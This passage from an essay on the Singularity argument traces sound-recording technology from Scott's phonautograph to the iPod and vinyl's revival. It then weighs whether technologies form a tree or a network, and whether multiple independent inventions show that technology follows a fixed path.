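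A *linear-progress narrative* is a history told as a single series of improvements leading to a known end. The series may also be a *lineage*, in which each technology uses parts, methods or knowledge from the one before. To find out whether it is, we have to look at what each inventor used.

### Soot, tinfoil and zinc

Édouard-Léon Scott de Martinville was editing a physiology textbook in Paris in 1853 when he thought of a machine that could capture sounds the way a camera captures images, as Giovannoni (2021) explains in *From the Recording Registry*. His phonautograph imitated the ear. In the 1857 design, which First Sounds' *Édouard-Léon Scott in his own words* summarizes, sound entered a funnel and shook two membranes with a sealed air space between them. A stylus on the second membrane traced the vibrations in soot on a glass plate. Scott later switched to paper wrapped around a cylinder.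 He expected people to read the tracings by eye, like shorthand, and neither he nor his contemporaries thought of playing them back. In 2008, Giovannoni and his colleagues played back an 1860 recording of "Au Clair de la Lune".

Thomas Edison reached the phonograph by another route. In the summer of 1877 he was trying to improve the telephone and developing a machine for the telegraph company Western Union that embossed messages on paper and could then repeat them. According to the Edison Papers, a research project at Rutgers University, he thought of the telephone as a "speaking telegraph" and planned to record its messages in a similar way. His assistant Charles Batchelor described an early test in an account included in the National Park Service's *Origins of Sound Recording*. The team soldered a needle to a telephone diaphragm, attached it to a wheel and stand from an automatic telegraph,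 and pulled waxed paper under the point while Edison recited "Mary had a little lamb". When they pulled the paper through again, they heard "ary ad elll am". That December, Edison's machinist built a tinfoil cylinder that drew on another of Edison's telegraph repeaters.

No surviving document shows whether Edison knew about the phonautograph in 1877. He apparently wrote in the margin of a book on acoustics that the phonautograph never gives a true record, but he may have written this after inventing the phonograph. Kurzweil lists the phonautograph among the phonograph's precursors, but this evidence shows only that it came first and resembled the phonograph, since both had a membrane, a stylus and a cylinder.

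Emile Berliner's gramophone, by contrast, built on Scott's work. Its needle moved from side to side, as Scott's had, whereas Edison's moved up and down, pressing deeper for louder sounds. In *The Gramophone*, a lecture from 1888, Berliner argued that Edison's method distorts the voice, because the resistance of foil or wax does not rise in proportion to the depth of the cut. He had seen a similar problem in his work on telephones, where long iron wires distort speech.

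*The Gramophone*, a Library of Congress history with the same title, describes the rest of Berliner's process. He coated a zinc disc with beeswax, let the needle clear fine lines in the coating and etched the lines with acid. He then electroplated the disc to make a metal negative that could stamp copies. He tried making the copies from celluloid and hard rubber before switching in 1895 to a shellac compound from a company that made electrical parts. Manufacturers could press these records in huge numbers, unlike wax cylinders, but people could no longer make recordings at home on the machine that played them.

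Even an inventor's own account of what influenced him can be unreliable. According to UCSB Library's *Introduction*, Berliner wrote in 1892 that he had based the gramophone on Scott's phonautograph and an idea of the French inventor Charles Cros. But in his 1888 lecture, he had said he learned of Cros only after applying for his patent.

### Vinyl, tape and hard disks

The long-playing record, or LP, which Columbia Records introduced in 1948, clearly descended from earlier discs. It was still flat, with a side-to-side groove. The Library of Congress's *Inside the Archival Box* (2019) notes that vinyl and the speed of 33⅓ revolutions per minute existed by the 1920s, and that a long-playing disc from RCA Victor had failed in the early 1930s. Columbia's engineers succeeded by perfecting a much finer groove. Stereo records later revived the abandoned up-and-down motion of Edison's cylinders and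 combined it with Berliner's side-to-side motion.

The compact cassette owes very little to the record. It stores sound as a pattern of magnetism on tape, without a groove or needle. The Danish engineer Valdemar Poulsen had recorded sound magnetically on steel wire in the 1890s, hoping to capture telephone messages. The Dutch company Philips introduced the cassette in 1963, after its engineers set out to replace bulky tape recorders. According to Philips' *Providing the soundtrack to people's lives*, the team's leader, Lou Ottens, had a wooden block cut to fit his jacket pocket and used it to set the size of the device. His engineers combined existing technologies and at first intended the device for speech rather than music.

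The Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979, was closely based on a cassette recorder designed mainly for speech. Sony used the recorder's case and mechanism, fitted a stereo head and removed the parts for recording, according to Walkman Central. Other parts came from elsewhere, including the transistors, smaller batteries, and tiny headphones with plastic diaphragms and lighter magnets that the historian Andre Millard mentions in *Sony Introduces the Walkman* (2023). Bad sound from small loudspeakers had held back small players, and the headphones solved this problem.

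The compact disc, which Sony and Philips developed together, brought back the record's flat shape and spiral track but took little else from it. A laser reads the track without touching it. The track holds numbers, 44,100 per second for each stereo channel, which the player turns back into sound. In the 1930s, telephone engineers had worked out how to represent speech as numbers, and in 1960 mathematicians published the codes that let a player correct errors caused by scratches.

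MP3 compresses sound by splitting it into frequency bands, estimating which parts listeners won't notice because louder sounds mask them, and storing those parts less precisely or leaving them out. The format grew out of German research on sending music over digital telephone lines.

The iPod depended on this compression. CD sound takes about 1.4 million bits per second (44,100 numbers × 16 bits × 2 channels), so the first iPod's 5-gigabyte hard disk would have held just under eight hours of it, or about 120 four-minute songs. Apple (2001) advertised room for 1,000 at launch. Other portable players already used hard disks, but the iPod was a fifth of their volume. IT History Society's *iPod 1st Generation* attributes the smaller size to the iPod's 1.8-inch disk, since competitors used 2.5-inch ones.

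Hard disks came from computers. They store data magnetically, as tape does, so the iPod and the Walkman both descend from magnetic recording. But the iPod descends through computing, not through the Walkman. Apple discontinued the last iPod in 2022, when most people already played music on their phones. Streaming services kept audio compression and replaced the portable disk with distant servers and a network connection.

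The series is therefore a continuous succession of uses, but only partly a line of descent. At several points, a new device took over an old one's job using technology from telephony or computing. Even then, designers drew on earlier devices, because they knew what people had bought before. Millard describes how Sony and its competitors spent the 1980s looking for a new version of the Walkman. Sony's portable CD player, the Discman, followed the Walkman concept exactly but had a completely different mechanism.

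### What the straight line gets right

There are good reasons to tell the story as a straight line. Readers can follow a row of familiar objects without understanding lasers or masking. The devices also belong in one story, even where they share no parts, because people in 1878 liked the idea of hearing a singer who was not in the room, and people still do.

Some measures also improved greatly. One roll of tinfoil held two minutes of sound, according to Historical Voices' *Introduction to Early Voices*. Radiomuseum's *SoundAbout -Walkman-Stowaway TPS-L2* gives the Walkman's weight, and Millard gives its price.

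| Device | Playing time | Weight | Early price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinfoil phonograph (1877) | 2 minutes per roll | Varied by model | Varied by model |
| LP (1948) | 45 minutes per record | Varied by player | Varied by player |
| Walkman (1979) | 60 or 90 minutes on a common cassette | 14.1 ounces | $200 |
| iPod (2001) | About 67 hours (1,000 four-minute songs) | 6.5 ounces | $399 |

The iPod held far more music than a cassette and weighed less than half as much as the Walkman. Price improved much less from one device to the next. After inflation, $200 in 1980 was worth about $430 in 2001, so the iPod was only slightly cheaper than the Walkman. Prices fell mostly while each device was on the market. Within ten years of the Walkman's launch, the cheapest personal stereos cost about $20.

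### What it leaves out

The usual series includes only the formats that succeeded, which makes the path look more direct than it was. Sony's digital audio tape offered better sound than any other portable format, but it was expensive and incompatible with other tapes, and few people outside recording studios bought it. Sony's MiniDisc could record, and the play-only version fitted in the palm of a hand and did not skip as the Discman did. In 1993, someone extending the series from the Walkman might reasonably have put the MiniDisc next.

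The measure of progress also changes from one product to the next. Columbia promoted the LP for its playing time and quiet surface, Sony made the Walkman portable, and Apple advertised the number of songs on an iPod. Applying any one of these measures to the whole series gives a different history. The move from CD to MP3 was a step backward in sound quality, because MP3 discards part of the sound. Home recording has an even less regular history. It was possible with the phonograph but not the gramophone, returned with the cassette, and was missing from the first Walkman.

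In *Where Music Will Be Coming From*, Kelly (2002) observed another such change as it happened. Industrial copying had made copies perfect and cheap, and digital copying then made them free. Kelly thought copies would be most valuable for being "liquid", meaning listeners could reorder, remix and alter them. Almost any sequence can look like progress if a historian is free to pick a new measure for each step.

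The British historian Herbert Butterfield described a related mistake in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were a British political party, and historians sympathetic to them told English history as the growth of liberty and parliamentary government. *Whig history* sorts people in the past into those who helped bring about the present and those who stood in the way. One of Butterfield's examples is religious freedom, which some historians credited to Protestant reformers such as Luther. But toleration came out of a long conflict between Protestants and Catholics, and neither side had wanted it at the start.

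A history that runs from the phonograph to the iPod can hide how many uses besides music Edison planned for the phonograph. In *The Phonograph and its Future* (North American Review, 1878), he wrote that its "main utility" would be letter-writing and other dictation. He also expected recorded books for blind people and hospital patients, elocution lessons, music, the last words of dying relatives, talking dolls, and a clock that would send a lover home at ten. He proposed connecting the phonograph to the telephone to keep an exact record of business conversations. Edison called the voice's loss of quality in playback "a non-essential", which was sensible for letters but not for opera.

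Music was on Edison's list, so Historical Voices goes too far when it claims that the major manufacturers did not anticipate public entertainment. But Edison and his rivals spent much of the 1880s trying to build an office machine, and his company turned to selling recorded music after the phonograph failed as a dictating device. The Walkman was not part of a long-term plan either. *Walkman Story* quotes Kuroki Yasuo, who led the Walkman's development, as saying that young engineers had made it just to see whether they could.

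Berliner's lecture is an early example of Whig history in this field. He arranged the telephone and the talking machine as two parallel series, each starting with a Frenchman's idea that Americans put into practice. He said the only step left to complete the parallel was to play sound directly from a Scott-style recording, and then presented the gramophone, which did this.

David Edgerton, another British historian, objects to such stories for a different reason. In *The Shock of the Old* (2006), he argues that most histories of technology are histories of invention, because they discuss each device when it is new and then move on. He wants historians to look more at *technology in use*, meaning the things people have at a given time, including old ones they repair and adapt. The German army of the Second World War had rockets, for example, but also relied on vast numbers of horses to pull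 guns and supplies. Edgerton also asks what people would have used instead, because even a very common technology may make little difference if there is a good alternative.

A history of how people used recorded music would differ from the usual series of inventions. The cassette appeared in 1963, but Millard reports that it was most dominant at the end of the 1980s, when it outsold vinyl records and CDs combined by two to one. The CD had been on sale for several years by then, so in a timeline of inventions the cassette would already have been superseded.

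### Kurzweil's forecast for the record

In 1999, Kurzweil used the phonograph record to illustrate his seven-stage life cycle of a technology, so we can compare his account with what happened next. In the passage that orsenthil reposted, Edison's machine is the invention, and the record reaches maturity in 1948 with the LP and RCA Victor's smaller 45-rpm disc. The cassette is the false pretender. Enthusiasts expected it to replace the record, but it distorted the sound and made it hard to jump to a chosen song. The CD dealt the "mortal blow". Kurzweil wrote that the record became obsolete in the first half of the 1990s and was "now approaching antiquity".

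Kurzweil estimated that obsolescence takes up 5 to 10 percent of a technology's life cycle. If the record's life began in 1877 and it became obsolete around 1993, the earlier stages lasted 116 years. Obsolescence would then take about 6 to 13 years, and antiquity would begin between 1999 and 2006.

US vinyl sales began to grow around that time. RIAA's *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026), from the American record industry's trade association, reports 19 years of growth, which puts the first in 2007. The table adds figures from RIAA's *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026). Amounts are US wholesale revenue, and changes are from the same period a year earlier.

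| Format | 2025 | Change | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl | $1,042.9 million | +9.3% | $543.8 million | +17.7% |
| CDs | $312.4 million | −7.8% | $171.1 million | +58.6% |
| Downloads | $272.6 million | −0.8% | $121.0 million | −12.7% |
| Streaming | $9,474.5 million | +3.1% | $4,890.7 million | +4.7% |

Americans bought 46.8 million vinyl records in 2025 and another 26.5 million in the first half of 2026. Vinyl now brings in more than three times as much revenue as CDs, which were supposed to have replaced it, and about four times as much as downloads, which people once bought for their iPods.

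The growth looks less dramatic in context. Music Business Worldwide reported that vinyl sales fell by 1 percent in the first half of 2025, so the 2026 increase is measured against a weak period. CD sales fell over 2025 as a whole, and one good half-year does not establish a revival. The Washington Times (2026) notes that vinyl had last earned $1 billion in 1983, but consumer prices have roughly tripled since then.

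Kurzweil was right that records would stop being the main way people listen to music. Streaming accounts for 82 percent of US recorded-music revenue, and vinyl for about 9 percent. But none of his seven stages describes a technology that declines and then grows for 19 years. Candles, as Kelly's article describes them, are a better comparison. Poor people burned them when electric light was new because they were cheap, but once electric light became common, candles at dinner became a sign of luxury. Vinyl may similarly have gained a new role, as something people buy even though they can already stream the music.

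Kurzweil's account of the cassette, which he treats as a pretender, is also doubtful. By Millard's figures, the cassette was far outselling the record by the end of the 1980s and was still outselling the CD. Someone using the seven stages in 1989 could have called the cassette the successor and the CD the pretender. The scheme makes the history look orderly partly because Kurzweil assigned the roles after he knew the outcome.

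### The iPod and the Victrola

The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson uses a similar series of devices to argue that there is no Singularity ahead. In an undated editorial for *Postscripts* magazine, he describes his mother's childhood in a small Kentucky town, where entertainment at home meant sheet music and a piano. She knew of the tenor Enrico Caruso only from newspapers until a record of his voice arrived by steamboat. Before she died, she had flown to New York and taken a phone call from Thailand. Bisson argues that these changes were the Singularity, and that the curve of change has since flattened toward the top of an S. He sees later inventions as refinements of things that already existed, and finds "the iPod in the Victrola", a record player with its horn hidden inside a cabinet.

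The iPod used a hard disk, a lithium battery and digital compression, none of which engineers had in 1906, when the Victrola went on sale. But both machines let people hear a chosen piece of music without a musician present. If that shared use is what matters, Bisson has a good case that the largest change came with the first recordings.

Playing time gives the opposite result. It rose from 2 minutes on tinfoil to 45 minutes on an LP in 71 years, doubling about every 16 years. It then rose to roughly 4,000 minutes on the iPod in 53 years, doubling about every 8 years. Three devices are too few to establish a trend, and a person can't listen to more than 24 hours of music a day, so further doublings soon matter little to the listener. Still, the same series can illustrate either acceleration or flattening, depending on whether the writer counts minutes or new kinds of experience.

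Neither pattern is much evidence about machine intelligence. Bisson thought computers would never output anything we hadn't told them to, but AI systems have since proved theorems that no human had managed to prove. That progress didn't depend on music players improving.

The series supports premise 1, because every device in it drew on older technology. But it gives no evidence of a common destination, because the last device depends on when the series was written. In 1906 it could have ended with the Victrola, and in 2001 with the iPod, which Apple no longer makes.

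## Whether all technologies belong to one family tree

The argument's second premise is that every line of technology connects to every other. How much this would prove depends on how the lines connect. In a *ladder*, each technology has one predecessor and one successor, as in the usual series from the phonograph to the iPod. In a *branching tree*, a technology still has one predecessor but can have many successors, and branches that separate never rejoin. In a *network*, a technology can also have several predecessors, so separate branches can rejoin. Miessler writes of one tree, but he also mentions people combining its branches, which would make it a network.

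Biologists usually draw the history of animals as a tree, because a wolf cannot pick up useful genes from an eagle. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber thought a culture was less like a single organism than like the fauna or flora of a region, which is a mixture of species with separate origins. In a 1948 textbook he described a tree of culture whose branches, unlike those of the tree of life, keep growing back together.

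### Cornets and borrowed designs

The paleontologist Niles Eldredge tested whether a family tree could describe the history of cornets, trumpet-like brass instruments that he had collected for decades. According to *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, he first drew 36 of them as a tree, using 17 features. The result looked more like a bush, because new features appeared in many lines in quick bursts. Eldredge attributed this to makers copying one another's innovations, which they could also add to older models.

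Around 1855, the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right side of the valves to the left. Other makers began to put left-hand bells on cheaper cornets that still had an older kind of valve. These instruments belong with the older models if a tree groups cornets by valve, and with the newer ones if it groups them by bell. Each grouping is correct about one part of the instrument, but a single tree can't show both.

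In 2007, Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a network of 39 cornets instead. They computed a tree, used a second program to suggest links across its branches, and kept only the links supported by at least one shared feature in a separate analysis. According to *Cornets*, other researchers probably could not repeat this procedure, so the individual links are uncertain. The choice of diagram can also depend on the researcher. Tëmkin and Eldredge drew the history of the Baltic psaltery, a plucked string instrument, as a tree, but a later analysis produced a network.

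### Technologies as combinations

In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, the economist W. Brian Arthur argues that radically new technologies arise mainly by combining existing ones, so borrowing may be more than a complication in a mostly tree-like history. Small improvements to the piston engine never added up to a jet engine. GPS combines satellites, computer chips, radio transmitters and receivers, and atomic clocks, all of which existed before it.

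In Arthur's account, technologies also put natural phenomena to use. Radar works because metal reflects radio waves. Oil refining, an example from Arthur's *The Nature of Technology*, works because the components of vaporized crude oil condense at different temperatures. But people usually need existing technology to exploit a phenomenon, as they needed radio equipment to build radar.

Arthur and Wolfgang Polak tried to reproduce this process on a computer. They gave the computer one simple logic circuit and a list of useful functions, and had it wire copies of the circuit together at random. Any circuit that performed a function on the list became a building block for later attempts. After about a quarter of a million steps, the computer had produced an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. When they removed the simpler functions from the list, the complex circuits never appeared.

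The experiment supports premise 1 by showing how useful intermediate stages can make complex inventions reachable. It cannot show that technology has a destination, since Arthur and Polak wrote the list of goals themselves. The circuits all had a common ancestor only because the experiment began with one component, whereas real technology began with several. Arthur writes that early humans used phenomena they found around them, such as the strength of plant fibres and the heat of friction, neither of which led to the other.

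Arthur says that every technology builds on layers of earlier ones. But the argument for a single Singularity also requires technologies to lead to later ones, and his account does not support that. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) says that most new technologies are useful only for their own purpose, and that only some become building blocks for others.

*An -ology of technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, asks what Arthur's theory lets us predict, and whether anybody had seriously doubted that technologies come from earlier ones. That general idea is hard to dispute. We learn more by measuring how often inventors combine technologies and how different those technologies are.

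### Two centuries of patents

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, did this with US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with one or more of about 161,000 codes, each standing for a technical capability, such as using certain superconductors for measurement and testing. When examiners introduce a new code, the Patent Office also applies it to older patents, so the labels are consistent across the period.

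Seventy-seven percent of the patents had at least two codes. Nearly half of 19th-century patents had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12 percent. Until around 1870, the number of codes grew about as fast as the number of patents. After that, new codes became much rarer, but the number of combinations kept growing about as fast as the number of patents. About six in ten new patents used a new combination of codes, and the other four reused an existing one. Inventors have therefore mostly recombined existing capabilities.

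But inventors often combined technologies from the same broad class. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes drew them all from one class. That share fell to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War and has since returned to about half. The patent for recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different sources, had 24 codes, 20 of them from one class. Inventors also used some codes very often and others hardly at all. These results suggest a network with dense clusters and fewer links between them.

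The codes describe only what is new about an invention. A patent with a single code may still use steel, screws and electricity, so the study understates how much inventions depend on earlier ones. The 60 percent figure also depends on how finely the Patent Office divides technology, since splitting a code in two can make an old combination look new.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that the share of patents based on a new combination rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. Youn and colleagues found a constant share, so the trend is unsettled. Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas also found that new patents still use more than 80 percent of all technologies ever developed. Arthur's claim that most technologies never become building blocks can still be true, because a broad category such as gears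 may stay in use for centuries even if most individual gear designs are never built on.

### The adjacent possible

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for what people could make next from what already exists. For example, ProSocial World (2025) says that hafted axes were in the adjacent possible hundreds of thousands of years ago, but trains were not. The steam engine put locomotives, and then trains, in the adjacent possible.

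The adjacent possible can grow much faster than the number of existing things. With n components, there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triples.

| Components | Pairs | Triples | Groups of any size from two up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 |

Doubling the number of components multiplies the pairs by about 4, the triples by 9.5 and the groups of any size by about 1,000.

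Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned this into an equation, with Kauffman as a co-author. If M is the number of kinds of goods in the economy, the number of new kinds at each step is

P × (α₁ × M + α₂ × pairs + α₃ × triples + α₄ × groups of four).

The first term covers changes to a single good. Each α is smaller than the one before, because larger combinations are less likely to work, and P scales the chance of success for combinations of every size. With the published settings (P is about 0.0006), an economy with 50 kinds of goods gains about 0.28 new kinds per step. One with 100 kinds gains about 4.4, nearly 16 times as many. The number of kinds therefore barely grows for a long time and then rises sharply. Koppl and colleagues identify this takeoff with the Industrial Revolution and say it was bound to happen eventually,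 without any special cause in England.

In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, the economist Arthur Diamond (2026) objects that the model gets the right curve because its creators chose numbers that produce it. No independent evidence supports setting P at 0.0006. The model also allows no combinations of more than four goods, although even a pencil combines wood, paint, graphite, a metal band and an eraser. And P stays fixed regardless of what inventors do or what laws they live under. Diamond adds that progress can reduce the number of goods, as when a smartphone replaced the phone, iPod and camera he used to carry on trips.

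Losing technologies can also prevent a takeoff. In *The TAP equation*, Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022) studied a version in which some existing objects disappear at every step. In one example that starts with two objects, losing 0.1 percent of objects per step delays the takeoff from 85 steps to 94. With a loss of 1 percent, there is no takeoff and everything eventually disappears. Koppl and colleagues avoid this result by counting only net additions. Since real societies do lose technologies, a takeoff is certain only if they invent new ones faster than they lose old ones.

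### More combinations than anyone can try

The equation treats every combination as if someone will try it. In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) argues that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn abundant potential ideas into usable ones. His example, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains, is Edison, who tried thousands of materials in his search for a light-bulb filament.

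Suppose a workshop can test 100 combinations a year. With 10 components, it can try every pair and triple in less than two years. With 20, trying every pair and triple takes about 13 years, and testing groups of every size would take more than 10,000 years. Beyond some point, extra components barely help the workshop, because it already has more combinations than it can test.

Most combinations are also useless. Jones repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most are "like chicken ice cream". In Jones's model, each combination is a recipe with a random value, and people use only the best one found so far. If very good recipes are rare enough, the value of the best one rises with the logarithm of the number tested, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Going from 10 ingredients to 20 raises the number of recipes from about a thousand to about a million, but the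 best recipe becomes only about twice as good. Explosive growth in the number of combinations can therefore produce ordinary, steady growth.

Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a limit on the number of inventors to their equation but leave it for future work. An intelligence explosion in Good's sense would loosen that limit by adding machines that can invent. Until then, most possible links between technologies will remain untried. The large number of possible links is therefore not evidence that any particular technology contributed to AI.

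### The ancestry of today's AI

The ancestry of today's AI systems is well documented, and it looks like a network. One line leads through the telephone, since Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, built the first transistor in 1947 while looking for a replacement for the vacuum tubes that amplified calls. Engineers later borrowed light-sensitive coatings from photoengraving, a way of making printing plates, to print patterns of tiny transistors on silicon. The most advanced machines for printing these patterns now weigh 180 tons and combine inputs from 5,000 suppliers, according to Jones.

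AI also uses technology developed for video games. Drawing a moving scene requires many simple calculations, so companies such as Nvidia designed graphics chips that perform them in parallel. Players who wanted better-looking games paid for that development. The chips also suited AI researchers, because training a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, requires huge numbers of similar calculations.

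The theory of neural networks is older than the transistor and the video game. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described nerve cells as simple logical switches. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed a network that could learn from examples. The method that made it practical to train networks with many layers became widely known in 1986 and relies on a rule from 17th-century calculus.

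The web brought these lines of technology together. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a neural network called AlexNet on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics cards made for gamers. People had posted the photographs online for their own reasons. The categories came from WordNet, a database of English words begun by a psychologist at Princeton. Later language models learned from web pages, books and online discussions, most of whose authors never expected a machine to learn from them.

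Many large fields have contributed very little to AI's design. Dentistry, obstetrics, leather tanning and fishing have employed huge numbers of people, but it is hard to find a part or method in a language model that came from them. They helped keep engineers fed and healthy, but counting that as a contribution would also mean counting things that aren't technologies, such as good weather.

Some contributions are easy to overlook, however. Winemaking contributed to computing, because Gutenberg's printing press included a wine press and printing later helped people make chips. If no link between tanning and AI is known, that may only be because nobody has looked hard enough.

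The web also provides a better argument for a single lineage. Language models learn from text about almost every subject, including dentistry and tanning, so nearly every field that people have written about has passed some knowledge to AI. This counts as a contribution by the definition used here, and no earlier machine drew on so many fields at once. But a model trained without any text on tanning would be almost the same, except that it would answer questions about leather less well. Astrology and fan fiction contributed in the same way, so calling a field a precursor of AI on this basis means little more than that somebody wrote about it.

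### Connection without a trunk

Fields of study borrow from one another as technologies do. Archaeologists, for example, use radiocarbon dating, which came from nuclear chemistry. It may well be possible to connect all fields through such borrowings, but this would require very few links. A chain of 999 links can connect 1,000 fields. Those fields form 499,500 possible pairs, so they could all be connected even if only 0.2 percent of the pairs had ever exchanged anything.

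A technology can be connected to AI without leading to it. Dentistry and AI both have ancestors in metalworking and electricity, and dentists now use AI, but none of these links runs from dentistry to AI. So even if all technologies are connected, many may not lead to the Singularity.

A trunk would require even more, since every line of technology would have to pass through the same central series of inventions. The ancestry of AI has no obvious series of this kind. Neural network theory and graphics chips, for example, each had a long history before researchers combined them, and neither descended from the other.

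Some lines of technology may die out. Officials in the Inca Empire recorded numbers, and perhaps other information, on knotted cords called khipus. After the Spanish conquest, writing gradually replaced the cords, and scholars still cannot read all of the surviving ones. Like some of the world's earliest writing, khipus recorded goods and debts, but no known line of descent connects them to the computer.

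## Independent invention as evidence of a fixed path

The argument's third premise is that technology follows a fixed path, so its later stages have to come. Nobody can rerun history to check this. The closest substitute is to look at *multiples*, which are discoveries or inventions that two or more people make independently. The British magazine The Psychologist explains the reasoning with the light bulb. Thomas Edison and the English inventor Joseph Swan developed similar lamps separately, so we would still have electric light if either man had never been born. If most inventions are like this, history should turn out much the same if it were rerun. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* compares this to re-rolling dice and getting a similar result.

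Independent inventions of the same thing are direct evidence that an individual inventor was replaceable. To say that the whole sequence of inventions was fixed, including the ones that made the light bulb possible, is a much larger claim.

### What the lists leave out

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person made independently, including calculus, the telegraph and oxygen. They listed six separate claimants to the electric railway, and thought it was bound to appear once people had railways and electric motors.

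Another sociologist, Robert Merton, went further. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including the ones that only one person is known to have made. The records probably miss many multiples, because scientists who hear that someone else has solved their problem usually drop it before they solve it themselves. But this also makes the hypothesis hard to test, since multiples confirm it and Merton can explain each single discovery as a multiple that the first announcement cut short.

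Merton (1963) was more cautious about inevitability. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he pointed out that we usually know who made a discovery but not how many others tried and failed. He warned that if funders supported only one or two teams to avoid duplication, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable".

Surveys of scientists suggest that duplication is common. Kevin Kelly collects several in *What Technology Wants*, including one by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom. In Kelly's account, 46 percent of 1,718 American scientists said that others had anticipated their work once or twice, and 16 percent said three times or more. The economist Matt Clancy gives slightly different figures for the same survey in *How common is independent discovery?*, reporting that 63 percent of 1,947 respondents had been anticipated at least once and 16 percent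 more than once. In both accounts, about six in ten scientists had been anticipated at least once.

However, these figures cover whole careers. Hagstrom also asked about current research, and only 1.2 percent of respondents said that someone had beaten them to it. Clancy assumes that they were halfway through their projects on average, and puts the risk for a whole project at about 2.5 percent. This is compatible with the career figures, because a scientist who works on 40 projects, with a 2.5 percent risk on each, has a 64 percent chance of being beaten at least once.

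Kelly also cites the economist Adam Jaffe's figures on patent disputes over who invented something first. In 45 percent of cases, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 percent within a year. But inventors are unlikely to end up in such a dispute unless they invented similar things at similar times, so the figures show how close together the inventions were in disputed cases, not how often simultaneous invention happens. Clancy compares 1,329 US rulings on such disputes from 1998 to 2014 with about 6.3 million successful patent applications, a rate of 0.02 percent. This rate excludes inventors who gave up without applying, but it is too low for Jaffe's figures to show that simultaneous invention is normal.

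Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer of an idea had dropped it. If someone else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing the idea each year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is between 54 and 67 percent. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, it is 12 percent. Promising ideas attract more researchers. In structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and similar molecules, the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. A list of famous discoveries will therefore include many that were made independently by more than one person, even if most discoveries have no second discoverer. Clancy concludes that major ideas are fairly secure against the loss of a discoverer, but minor ones are not. He makes an exception for major ideas whose importance people recognise only afterwards, since few researchers look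 for them.

### The discoveries nobody made

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton studied how many people make each discovery. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, and that they work independently. The number who succeed then follows a *Poisson distribution*. If μ is the average number of discoverers for each possible discovery, the share of possible discoveries that exactly n people make is

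μⁿ × e^(−μ) / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! means 1 × 2 × … × n (with 0! equal to 1).

| Number of discoverers | Average of 1 | Average of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 14% |
| One | 37% | 27% |
| Two or more | 26% | 59% |

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, more than a quarter of them are multiples, enough to fill a long list. Yet nobody makes 37 percent of them in the period.

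Nobody can list the discoveries that people failed to make, so researchers have to estimate μ from the ones they did make. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of discoveries with three discoverers to those with two is μ/3. If a list has a third as many triples as doubles, the estimate of μ is therefore 1.

In *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton reports that the Poisson distribution predicted almost all of the variation in the lists from Merton and from Ogburn and Thomas. Kelly takes this as evidence that inventors are interchangeable. He compares discovery to a lottery in which the greatest scientists buy the most tickets. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for example, made 30 discoveries that others also made independently. But Simonton argued in 1978 that discoveries are improbable enough that a large proportion fail completely, so progress is "to a large measure indeterminate". In his view,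 luck matters so much that the theory of great geniuses is no better than the theory that society makes discoveries inevitable.

A defender of the fixed path can reply that a discovery missed in one period may come in the next. If the average stays at one discoverer per decade, the chance that a discovery remains unmade after 50 years is only 0.7 percent. This is a good reply if people keep working on the problem, but fields change and researchers move to other problems. We also cannot learn from the Poisson model which discoveries people missed. Technology would develop in much the same way without minor details, but it might not if one of the missed discoveries would have opened up a new field.

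### The general type and the particular form

Kelly separates the general type of an invention, which he thinks is bound to appear, from its particular form, which depends on the inventor, the available materials, money and luck. Historians have counted 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Edison, and their bulbs had different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly believes the electric incandescent bulb was inevitable but Edison's design was not. He also counts the microphone, the laser and the transistor as inevitable, but not the iPod.

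The distinction is sensible, but the result depends on how broadly we describe the type. A campfire counts as "a way to make light", while an exact description of Edison's bulb fits no other invention. Ogburn and Thomas faced the same difficulty when they listed the phonograph as a multiple by Edison, Charles Cros and, with a question mark, Scott de Martinville. All three worked on recording sound, but Scott did not think of playing it back. If his phonautograph counts as the same invention, then the invention does not include playback, the feature that made a record industry possible.

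For a fixed path, the types have to be specific enough to make the next step possible. One of Kelly's own examples suggests that this is harder than it sounds. During the Second World War, teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States separately discovered the four-factor formula. It multiplies four numbers to find out whether each generation of neutrons in a very large nuclear reactor would outnumber the one before. (Kelly describes it as a formula for making a bomb, but it belongs to the theory of reactors.)

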